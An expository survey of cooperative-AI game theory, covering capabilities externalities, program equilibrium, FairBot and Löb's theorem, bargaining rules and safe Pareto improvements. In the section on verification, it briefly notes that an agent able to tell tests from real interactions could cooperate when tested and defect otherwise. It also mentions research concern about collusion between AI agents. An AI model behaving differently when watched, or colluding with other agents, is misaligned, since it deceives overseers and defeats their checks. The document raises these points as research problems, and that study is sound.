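# Does game-theoretic research on cooperation advance AI capabilities?

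## What counts as a capabilities externality, and which research is in question

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that took its name around 2020, use it to study how AI systems acting for different people, companies or states could reach agreements and avoid costly conflict. Safety is a large part of the motive. In an introductory post, *Cooperative AI*, an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such research, explains the worry that two groups may each own a system that does what its owners want, and the systems' rational choices may still leave both groups with a worse outcome than one they could have had. Some of the research trains AI agents and measures how they behave, and some consists only of definitions, arguments and theorems. Does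 this theoretical work therefore do little to advance AI capabilities, or do people later use its ideas in the agents they build?

### Safety work that makes systems more capable

A capabilities externality is an unintended contribution of safety-motivated research to what AI systems can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) illustrate the idea with three models in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on a safety metric. She may produce model B, which scores higher but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher and is also more capable in general. The externality is the general capability gain from A to C. A more capable model can make fewer mistakes but also do more damage, so C's net effect on safety is unclear despite its higher score. Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with general capabilities, such as accuracy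 on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and sequential decision-making in typical environments. They don't claim that such gains are bad in themselves.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers from a language model and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. This is useful for safety because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down as a rule. But people also tend to prefer the cleverer answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to language models trained this way on summarization, question-answering and code generation, and warn that learning "human values" of this sort can amount to making a model more generally intelligent.

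Researchers who work on human feedback have conceded the point. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised feedback, includes a risk questionnaire in which the researchers answer that their work advances no applied task directly, but that better reward models may bring further capability gains. RLHF is also the example that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give of a capability externality in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

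The size of the effect is much less settled. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* responds to the charge that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI systems more useful and profitable. The post finds the charge unpersuasive because RLHF was not very important commercially at the time of writing, when imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy human examples, worked nearly as well. If that is right, most of the gain would have come without RLHF, and only the difference counts as an externality. A remark in the LessWrong exchange on *The case for a negative alignment tax* (the "tax" is the performance lost or effort needed to make a system behave well) argues that people who judge outputs without set criteria will probably reward both ethical and helpful answers. RLHF would then raise alignment and performance together, at least if performance means what people prefer.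 But the remark also notes a drawback, since users often complain that such systems refuse some requests.

### Why researchers ask about spillover

An unintended gain matters most to people who care about the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, illustrates this with seat belts and fast cars. If the cars arrive well before the belts, more people die, even though both inventions eventually exist. A safety result that brings protection and dangerous capabilities forward by the same amount does not improve the order.

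For empirical work, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test that measures how much a method improves its safety metric and how it affects correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of labelled images) or reward in Atari games. Anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen, does well on this test. Detectors get better as image classifiers get more accurate, but some methods improve detection without substantial gains in accuracy. Two years later, in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) still described the relation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as unclear.

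Bucknall and colleagues note that a state may hesitate to join a rival in safety research if the results could advance the frontier of harmful capabilities, and they suggest verification mechanisms and shared protocols as comparatively suitable areas for joint work. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that individual researchers weigh the risk whenever they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish, since publishing is often irreversible. It admits that nobody yet knows clearly what differential development would look like in cooperative AI, much as it might have been hard to see why seat belts would matter before the first car accidents.

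Avoiding every externality also has drawbacks. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that a safety community that stays away from anything useful, and perhaps from engineering altogether, would be badly placed to implement its own proposals later. Some capability gains may also be welcome. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* says governments should encourage AI that finds mutually beneficial trades and treaties, along with AI for forecasting and policy analysis. So even if research on cooperation does make systems more capable, it still matters which capabilities it improves.

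### Four abilities and two kinds of research

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets the agenda for the field. It sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups and illustrates them with self-driving cars. Understanding means taking into account the consequences of one's actions and the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others. For example, a car should allow for the possibility that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't noticed it. Communication means sharing information that others can interpret and trust, such as a warning to the cars behind about debris on the road. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future actions, and it is credible if others can rely on it. One car may let another cut across its lane only if the other is sure to keep moving. Institutions are the norms, rules and authorities that support the other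 three, such as the convention of driving on one side of the road, or congestion pricing.

These headings cut across a distinction that matters for spillover. General capabilities are useful across most tasks, as reasoning, coding and planning are. Strategic capabilities give an agent influence over other agents; making credible threats and predicting an opponent's moves are examples. Understanding belongs partly to both, since Dafoe and colleagues include under it the prediction of what one's own actions will do in the world, which they call the heart of ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Commitment sits almost wholly on the strategic side: an agent alone with a mathematics problem gains little from being able to bind itself towards others. An agent could therefore become much better at threats without scoring a point more on ImageNet or Atari, and the test that Hendrycks and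 Mazeika propose would not register the change. (The four abilities are dual-use, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and the Foundation employee's post adds that people outside the field are developing them anyway.)

Much of cooperative AI is ordinary machine learning. Dafoe and colleagues are enthusiastic about deep learning and want training environments in which cooperative abilities are crucial to success, learnable and measurable. They cite work on Hanabi, a card game whose players win or lose together, and on Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen as a team. Such research produces trained agents, code and benchmarks, and it can have externalities directly. An agent that learns to do well at joint tasks may also plan better at other tasks, and anyone can reuse the training method.

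Conceptual research produces definitions, arguments and theorems without training any system. It includes much of bargaining theory and the study of program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another. The test above does not apply to this research because there is no model A and model B to compare. Such research can have an externality only if somebody uses its ideas to design, train or operate an AI system. This makes its externality harder to measure than that of RLHF, but not necessarily small.

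The line between the two kinds of work is usable but not sharp, and algorithms are close to it. An algorithm is not a trained system, but a programmer can run it at once, which is not true of most theorems. For example, research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimization, a procedure that improves a strategy by tracking how much better other choices would have done. Dafoe and colleagues report that it later improved the performance of algorithms in games where players' interests only partly conflict. The word "conceptual" can also mislead. The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, meaning their reasoning on questions, such as those of philosophy, that have no known answer to check against. Its backers chose the project because they expect it to help safety more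 than capabilities research would, but it works on AI systems directly, so it is not conceptual research in the sense used here.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Most of the theory starts from two small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. One can think of two states deciding whether to hold back from an arms race or to arm. With the customary payoffs, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

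| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

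Dafoe and colleagues stress that better understanding and communication do not help here, because the players already know everything about the game and nothing penalizes breaking a promise to cooperate. Commitment helps only if it is conditional. If the row player binds herself to cooperate no matter what, the column player defects and gets 5. If she binds herself to cooperate if and only if he does, he gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates. Such a commitment is hard to build when neither player sees the other's move in time. Contracts and reputation are the familiar ways to do it, and programs that can read each other's code are another.

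Repetition can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose the two players play repeatedly with no known end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is at least one half. Players who care enough about the future can therefore sustain cooperation without outside enforcement, though mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium.

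In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each driver gets 0 if they crash and 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

Here each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, going straight half the time. Swerving and going straight then both bring 0.75 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change, but they crash one time in four. Rationality alone does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and much of bargaining theory deals with it. Safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents interact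 that leave none of them worse off however they would have played originally, are one attempt to limit the damage when players fail to solve it.

Commitment also works differently in Chicken. It lets two players escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it can win one player the larger share or leave both with nothing. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel commits unconditionally to going straight. The other driver's best reply is to swerve, so the first driver gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.5. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash and both get 0.

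### Three positions

Few authors have argued at length about how conceptual research on such games affects AI capabilities, but there are three possible positions. The first is that the spillover is small, because proving theorems about idealised agents does not train any system, and because the theorems might improve how agents deal with one another but would have little effect on reasoning or coding. The second is that the spillover is real, because a designer can build a commitment scheme or a bargaining rule into an agent long after the idea is published, and AI systems that can read papers and write code may shorten the delay. The third is that the theory probably has little practical influence, in which case it adds little to either capabilities or safety.

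## Program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. This is one way for players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to make conditional commitments. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a cooperative program for this setting in the 1980s. Most later work builds on the version that Tennenholtz (2004) published as *Program Equilibrium*.

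### A program that cooperates with its copies

Tennenholtz had in mind software agents on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Each would rather keep her own space closed whatever the other does, but both prefer two open disks to two closed ones, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of choosing directly, each hands a program to a shared computer, which runs both. Tennenholtz borrows John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A programmer can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

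Suppose both players submit this program. The comparison succeeds, so both programs cooperate and, with the usual payoffs, each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the comparison fails, the opponent's program defects, and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

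Defecting is still the better move in the underlying game, whatever the opponent does. But switching to a program that defects may make the opponent's program defect too, which would remove the gain from defecting. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both programs always defect, neither player has a reason to switch.

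*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. A programmer could supply a list of acceptable programs, but then she has to work out for herself, in advance, which programs to trust.

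In *49*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2026) discussed the problem with Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Oesterheld said cooperation fails if one program has an extra space, or if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other writes the same rule in the opposite order. Two people who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write complicated programs at different times probably can't. Looser text checks can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for particular words, and he thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

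### Programs that look for proofs

A better program would respond to what the opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues credit to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects only if there is none. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

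It's much less obvious what happens when FairBot meets itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and the other is waiting for the same kind of proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. Write P for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □P for "P has a proof". The argument has three steps:

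1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if P has a proof. So □P → P is true, and one can prove this in Peano arithmetic just by inspecting the code.
2. By Löb's theorem, if □P → P has a proof in Peano arithmetic, then so does P.
3. So P has a proof. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

□P → P does not have a proof for every sentence P, even though it means only that P is true if it has a proof. If P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, which a consistent arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents Gödel's result as this special case of Löb's. The condition in step 2 is therefore hard to meet, and FairBot meets it only because its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation.

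The theorem has a short proof that uses a self-referential sentence. Let L be a sentence equivalent to □L → P, meaning "if this sentence has a proof, then P". If L has a proof, then □L → P has one too. So does □L, because arithmetic is strong enough to verify any particular proof. Together they give a proof of P. Carrying out this reasoning inside arithmetic proves □L → □P. Since □P → P has a proof by assumption, □L → P has one too. This is equivalent to L, so L has a proof. Therefore □L has a proof, and so does P.

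The copies cooperate because they look for a proof of cooperation. Oesterheld told Filan that, by the same logic, programs that look for a proof of defection, and defect when they find it, will defect against each other.

The two programs also need not be identical. Suppose two people write FairBot separately. Let A be the sentence that the first version cooperates, and B the sentence that the second does. Each version cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both A and B true, so Löb's theorem applies to the combined sentence. Barasz and colleagues show that the two versions cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in which language models write the programs, includes the same derivation of FairBot's cooperation.

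No one can run FairBot as described, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a bounded version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of up to k characters. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate once k is large enough, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. This is true even though the circularity looks worse than FairBot's, since DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters about the result of a search through all proofs of up to that length. According to Oesterheld, the two players can cooperate even if they use different limits.

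Critch and colleagues apply the idea to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. They found some designs that cooperate where one would expect defection and others that do the opposite, so a designer can't rely on intuition to predict whether two such programs will cooperate. They also list ten open problems.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 5. This weakness bears on what the theory might do for AI systems. Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent, because without that assumption one can't prove that an opponent such as FairBot will fail to find a proof. PrudentBot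 cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose side one takes, because PrudentBot's extra payoff comes entirely from exploiting a harmless opponent.

### Programs that run each other

A program could also simulate its opponent instead of using logic to predict what it will do. Two programs that both do this never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, one simulation in the chain eventually cooperates outright and each program above it copies that move, so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated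 games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

If ε = 0.1, a program that always defects sees its opponent cooperate one time in ten and defect otherwise, so it earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average. It would have earned 3 by cooperating. Each program in a chain of simulations stops the chain with probability 0.1, so a chain takes 1/0.1 = 10 program runs on average, counting the first. Lowering ε to 0.01 would cut the defector's payoff to 1.04 but raise the average to 100 runs.

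ε must not be too large either. Consider a player whose program defects only occasionally. Each defection against a cooperator brings an extra 2, but it also makes the opponent more likely to defect: with probability 1 − ε the opponent is copying, and a copied defection costs the player 3 if she is cooperating herself. Occasional defection therefore pays once 3(1 − ε) is less than 2, that is, once ε exceeds one third. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and the equilibrium then survives up to ε = 2/3.

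The same note shows that these approaches are compatible. If DupocBot can prove that Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and then so does the simulating program, whether it copies DupocBot's move or cooperates outright. Löb's theorem then implies that DupocBot can prove the simulating program cooperates, so both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program, provided PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Two developers could therefore, in principle, choose different methods without communicating and still have their programs cooperate, which makes it easier to imagine someone using the theory outside a tournament.

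In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider simulation more practical than proof search, and they like that it treats two programs the same if they behave the same. The simulation program is also easy to write. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, gives it in a few lines of Python but lists potentially long run times as a drawback. A programmer could put this program into an agent more easily than any other described here.

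However, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld's program does not work in general for three or more players. The simplest extension to three players, in which each program simulates both of the others, shows why. At ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 further simulations on average, so the simulations can multiply faster than they stop.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

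Tennenholtz's main theorem also applies to games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's threat point is the most she can get when all the others try to minimize her payoff. If a set of strategies, one per player, gives each player at least her threat point, then some program equilibrium leads to exactly those strategies. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games.

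The construction extends CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the programs match, each player follows her part of the target. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to her threat point. Nobody can gain by deviating, because the target gives each player at least her threat point.

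The problem is that so many outcomes can be equilibria. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first player gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player accepts 1.8 because the alternative is the threat point, which is 1. Oesterheld sums up the theorem by saying that in some sense "almost everything can happen", although it can't be an equilibrium for one player always to cooperate while the other always defects, since the cooperator would get 0.

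In Chicken, a driver whose opponent goes straight can still get 0.5 by swerving, so 0.5 is the threat point and going straight is the punishment. The program equilibria include both drivers swerving and either driver getting 1.5 while the other gets 0.5. Suppose each player submits a program of Tennenholtz's kind that targets the equilibrium she prefers. Because the texts differ, each program treats the other player as a deviator and goes straight. The players crash, and both get less than the threat point. Reading each other's code doesn't prevent this, because the players never agreed on which equilibrium to aim for. Such programs can enforce an agreement once the players have settled on it, but choosing the agreement is a matter for bargaining theory.

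### Machine-checked proofs and partial transparency

Theorems about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues rebuilt much of the theory in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Critch and colleagues had worked with an unspecified extension of Peano arithmetic and assumed that it handled proofs efficiently enough. Duclaux and colleagues specified a particular proof system and proved what they needed about it, including the bounded form of Löb's theorem. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. The researchers mention that checked proofs might serve as a training signal for future proof-writing systems.

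Duclaux and colleagues also resolve one of the ten open problems, the outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot, at least for their own proof system. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. In their system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would need a proof that CupodBot also cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

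The formalization also shows that such questions become hard even for small programs. Duclaux and colleagues could decide 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve small programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about proof length. In these pairings, one program must prove, within its limit, that another program's search has failed, and that proof may need to be longer than anything in the search.

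In practice, an agent will seldom see all of another agent's code. It may query the other agent, or know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore model each program as assigning probabilities to its possible opponents. They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program also has a caution level, and it cooperates only if the probability that its opponent is suitable is at least that high.

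They then calculated the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight programs, and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly drawn populations ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With less transparency there was a sharp threshold. At a caution level of 0.8, and with information about how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that demanded certainty needed all of it. (The researchers have collusion between AI agents in mind, so for them more cooperation is not necessarily good news.)

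The direction of this result is more informative than the numbers, which depend on the eight small programs the researchers chose. The outcomes of two pairings among these programs are undecided, so the researchers assumed one answer for the main results and repeated the analysis with the other. Under the second assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold, and with full transparency 959 of the 1,000 populations reached it. The simulations suggest how a population might settle on cooperation instead of defection. They provide little evidence about unequal agreements, since none of the eight programs cooperates only on terms like the 60 per cent arrangement.

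### What an agent would need

To use these results, an agent needs a policy (the rule that determines its actions) that others can read, some proof that the code it shows is the code it runs, and enough computation to reason about its counterpart. The theorems assume readable policies, which is natural for a ten-line program, but developers today build agents on large neural networks, and having a network's weights is very different from being able to prove what it will do. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but asks which real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan treats the theory as a model of agents whose beliefs about each other are good but may fall short of proof, and says that something like Löb's theorem may or may not hold for them. Duclaux and colleagues see the gap between their toy programs and large language models as a main obstacle to applying the theory, and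 hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help.

Simulation requires less, since an agent can run a program without understanding it. But the agent still needs a copy, and the owner may refuse to give one. Oesterheld mentions trading firms, which have little reason to show competitors how their bots work because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. Reading the code may also fail to reveal some facts, such as how much the other side values its goods. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* claims to be the first study of program equilibrium with such private information.

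The theorems also assume that the code each player shows is the code that runs. This holds in Tennenholtz's model because both players submit their programs to one computer, which runs them. Two companies that run their agents on their own servers have no such guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what her program does without changing what her opponent observes, the program game leads to the same outcomes as the original game (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Testing an agent does not solve the problem if the agent can tell tests from real interactions, because it can then cooperate in tests and defect elsewhere.

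The theorems partly settle how much computation these programs need. The bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that a finite search is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate, but not how long the search must be. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they prove what their programs do instead of running them. For simulation, the average number of runs is known in advance. At ε = 0.1, a decision between two players takes about ten runs of their policies, which requires little computation for a small program but could require a great deal for an agent that needs hours for a single run.

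## Bargaining theory and safe Pareto improvements

Players who want their programs to enforce an agreement must first choose one. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one of the possible divisions of gains, given the disagreement point, which is what each player gets if talks fail. John Nash published the best-known solution in 1950, and Kalai and Smorodinsky published a rival in 1975. The two rules can pick different divisions, and players who insist on different rules may gain nothing. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the harm from such failures without first settling which rule is right.

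### Two rules for dividing a gain

Write u₁ and u₂ for the players' payoffs under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Kalai and Smorodinsky start from the most that each player could gain. Their solution is the efficient agreement at which both players get the same fraction of their own maximum. (An agreement is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other agreement makes one player better off without making another worse off.)

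Suppose two players can split one unit of a good and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first player's utility is her share, x. The second player's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x), so each additional bit of the good matters less to him. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), which gives the first player 0.667 and the second 0.333. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most they could gain. That maximum is 1 for both players, so their utilities must be equal. Solving x = √(1 − x) gives the first player 0.618 and the second 0.382.

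Both rules are defensible. Neither depends on the units used to measure a player's utility, so doubling all of the second player's utilities changes neither split. By contrast, maximizing the sum of the utilities gives the first player three quarters of the good before the doubling and nothing after it. Nash's solution also stays the same if the players lose an option they would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, but it ensures that a player never ends up with less when new possibilities raise the most she can get at every payoff of the other player's.

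The first player does better under Nash's rule and the second under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If each insists on the rule that favours them, the first demands 0.667 of the good and the second demands 0.382. The demands total 1.049, more than the whole good, so bargaining fails and both get nothing, although the divisions under the two rules differ by less than 5 per cent of the good.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of conflict normative disagreement. It considers companies that separately train agents to negotiate for them and deploy the agents without agreeing on a rule. In its simplest example, two players want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Different reasonable principles favor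 different options. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between the two gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the largest product of the two payoffs.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with algorithms meant to produce cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. The agents typically still cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar grid game, which both have one obvious way to cooperate. In a repeated version of the concert game and a grid game with the same kind of conflict, the agents did slightly worse if they had learned the same principle and much worse if they had learned different ones.

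Stastny and colleagues found that more flexible agents, which had a list of acceptable principles instead of just one, did better. If the other agent seems to follow a different principle, the flexible agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only what it classifies as defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two lists had no principle in common. But an agent with two principles on its list ends up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on, so a developer who expects flexible opponents has a reason to build a stubborn agent.

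Applying a bargaining solution takes little computation, and a developer can use one as a training objective, as Stastny and colleagues did. But the agent needs to know both sides' utilities, and people have reasons to misreport theirs. In the example above, the second player gets a third of the good under Nash's rule. If he could convince the first player that his utility equaled his share, he would get half.

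### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2022 for people who delegate a game to agents and cannot predict how the agents will play it. An SPI changes the game, or the agents' instructions, so that no player ends up worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over some territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither party has to accept the other's idea of a fair division, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

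The difficulty is to show that a change is an improvement when nobody knows what would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "unsolved and probably unsolvable". They therefore don't try to predict how agents will play any one game. They make two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another:

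1. Deleting a strictly dominated action does not change how agents play. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better for the player whatever the others do.
2. Agents play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second by renaming actions and, for each player, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

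The second assumption is plausible because such a change preserves the strategic structure, including the equilibria. If a new game is isomorphic to the old one and each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching old outcome, the players can prefer the new game without any view about how the agents will play either game.

### Chicken with Concede

One way to build such a game is to let the players make moves that have no effect in themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced these token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). For example, each player might write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a slip of paper. The slips matter only because the players have already committed to act in the real game according to the result. Others need to be able to check afterwards that the players kept this commitment, but they don't need to read anyone's code.

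Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always brings the second player 0, while swerving brings him 1 or 3, so he never concedes. Yet the players' payoffs add up to 8 if he does, and to at most 6 otherwise. The players could share this surplus if the first player could commit to compensating the second. They agree to play a token game with only two moves, Dare and Swerve, and to produce the following payoffs:

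| Tokens | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Dare and Concede; the first player pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Dare and Concede; the first player pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Dare and Concede; the first player pays 4 |

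Each new payoff is 0.5v + 2.5, where v is the old payoff. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the original game with Concede removed. For example, both have an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six. Payoffs of 5 stay the same, and all others rise.

An ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, does not have this advantage. If each player is confident that the other would swerve anyway, both expect to lose by agreeing to the toss. They can keep that belief and still accept the token game. A player who plans to dare and thinks the other will swerve expects 5 in both games, and she does better in the token game if she is wrong.

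### When such improvements exist

This example would not work without the surplus from conceding. In the ordinary game of Chicken described earlier, the payoffs add up to 2 in every outcome except the crash, so payments between the drivers cannot produce an SPI.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove exactly when a token game with payments can produce a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The result depends on which outcomes remain after dominated actions are deleted repeatedly until there are none left. If none of the remaining outcomes has the highest total payoff in the full game, an SPI exists, because the players can share the difference. If some do, an SPI exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes, that payoff is her highest or lowest among the remaining outcomes, and she has at least one other possible payoff.

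These conditions follow from the shape of the map from old payoffs to new ones. An outcome with the highest total cannot change, since raising one player's payoff would lower another's. Each player's map is a straight line that slopes upwards, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. If it leaves only a middle payoff unchanged, it must lower some payoff above or below it. In ordinary Chicken, each driver gets 0.5, 1 or 1.5 in the outcomes with the highest total, so none of the payoffs can change.

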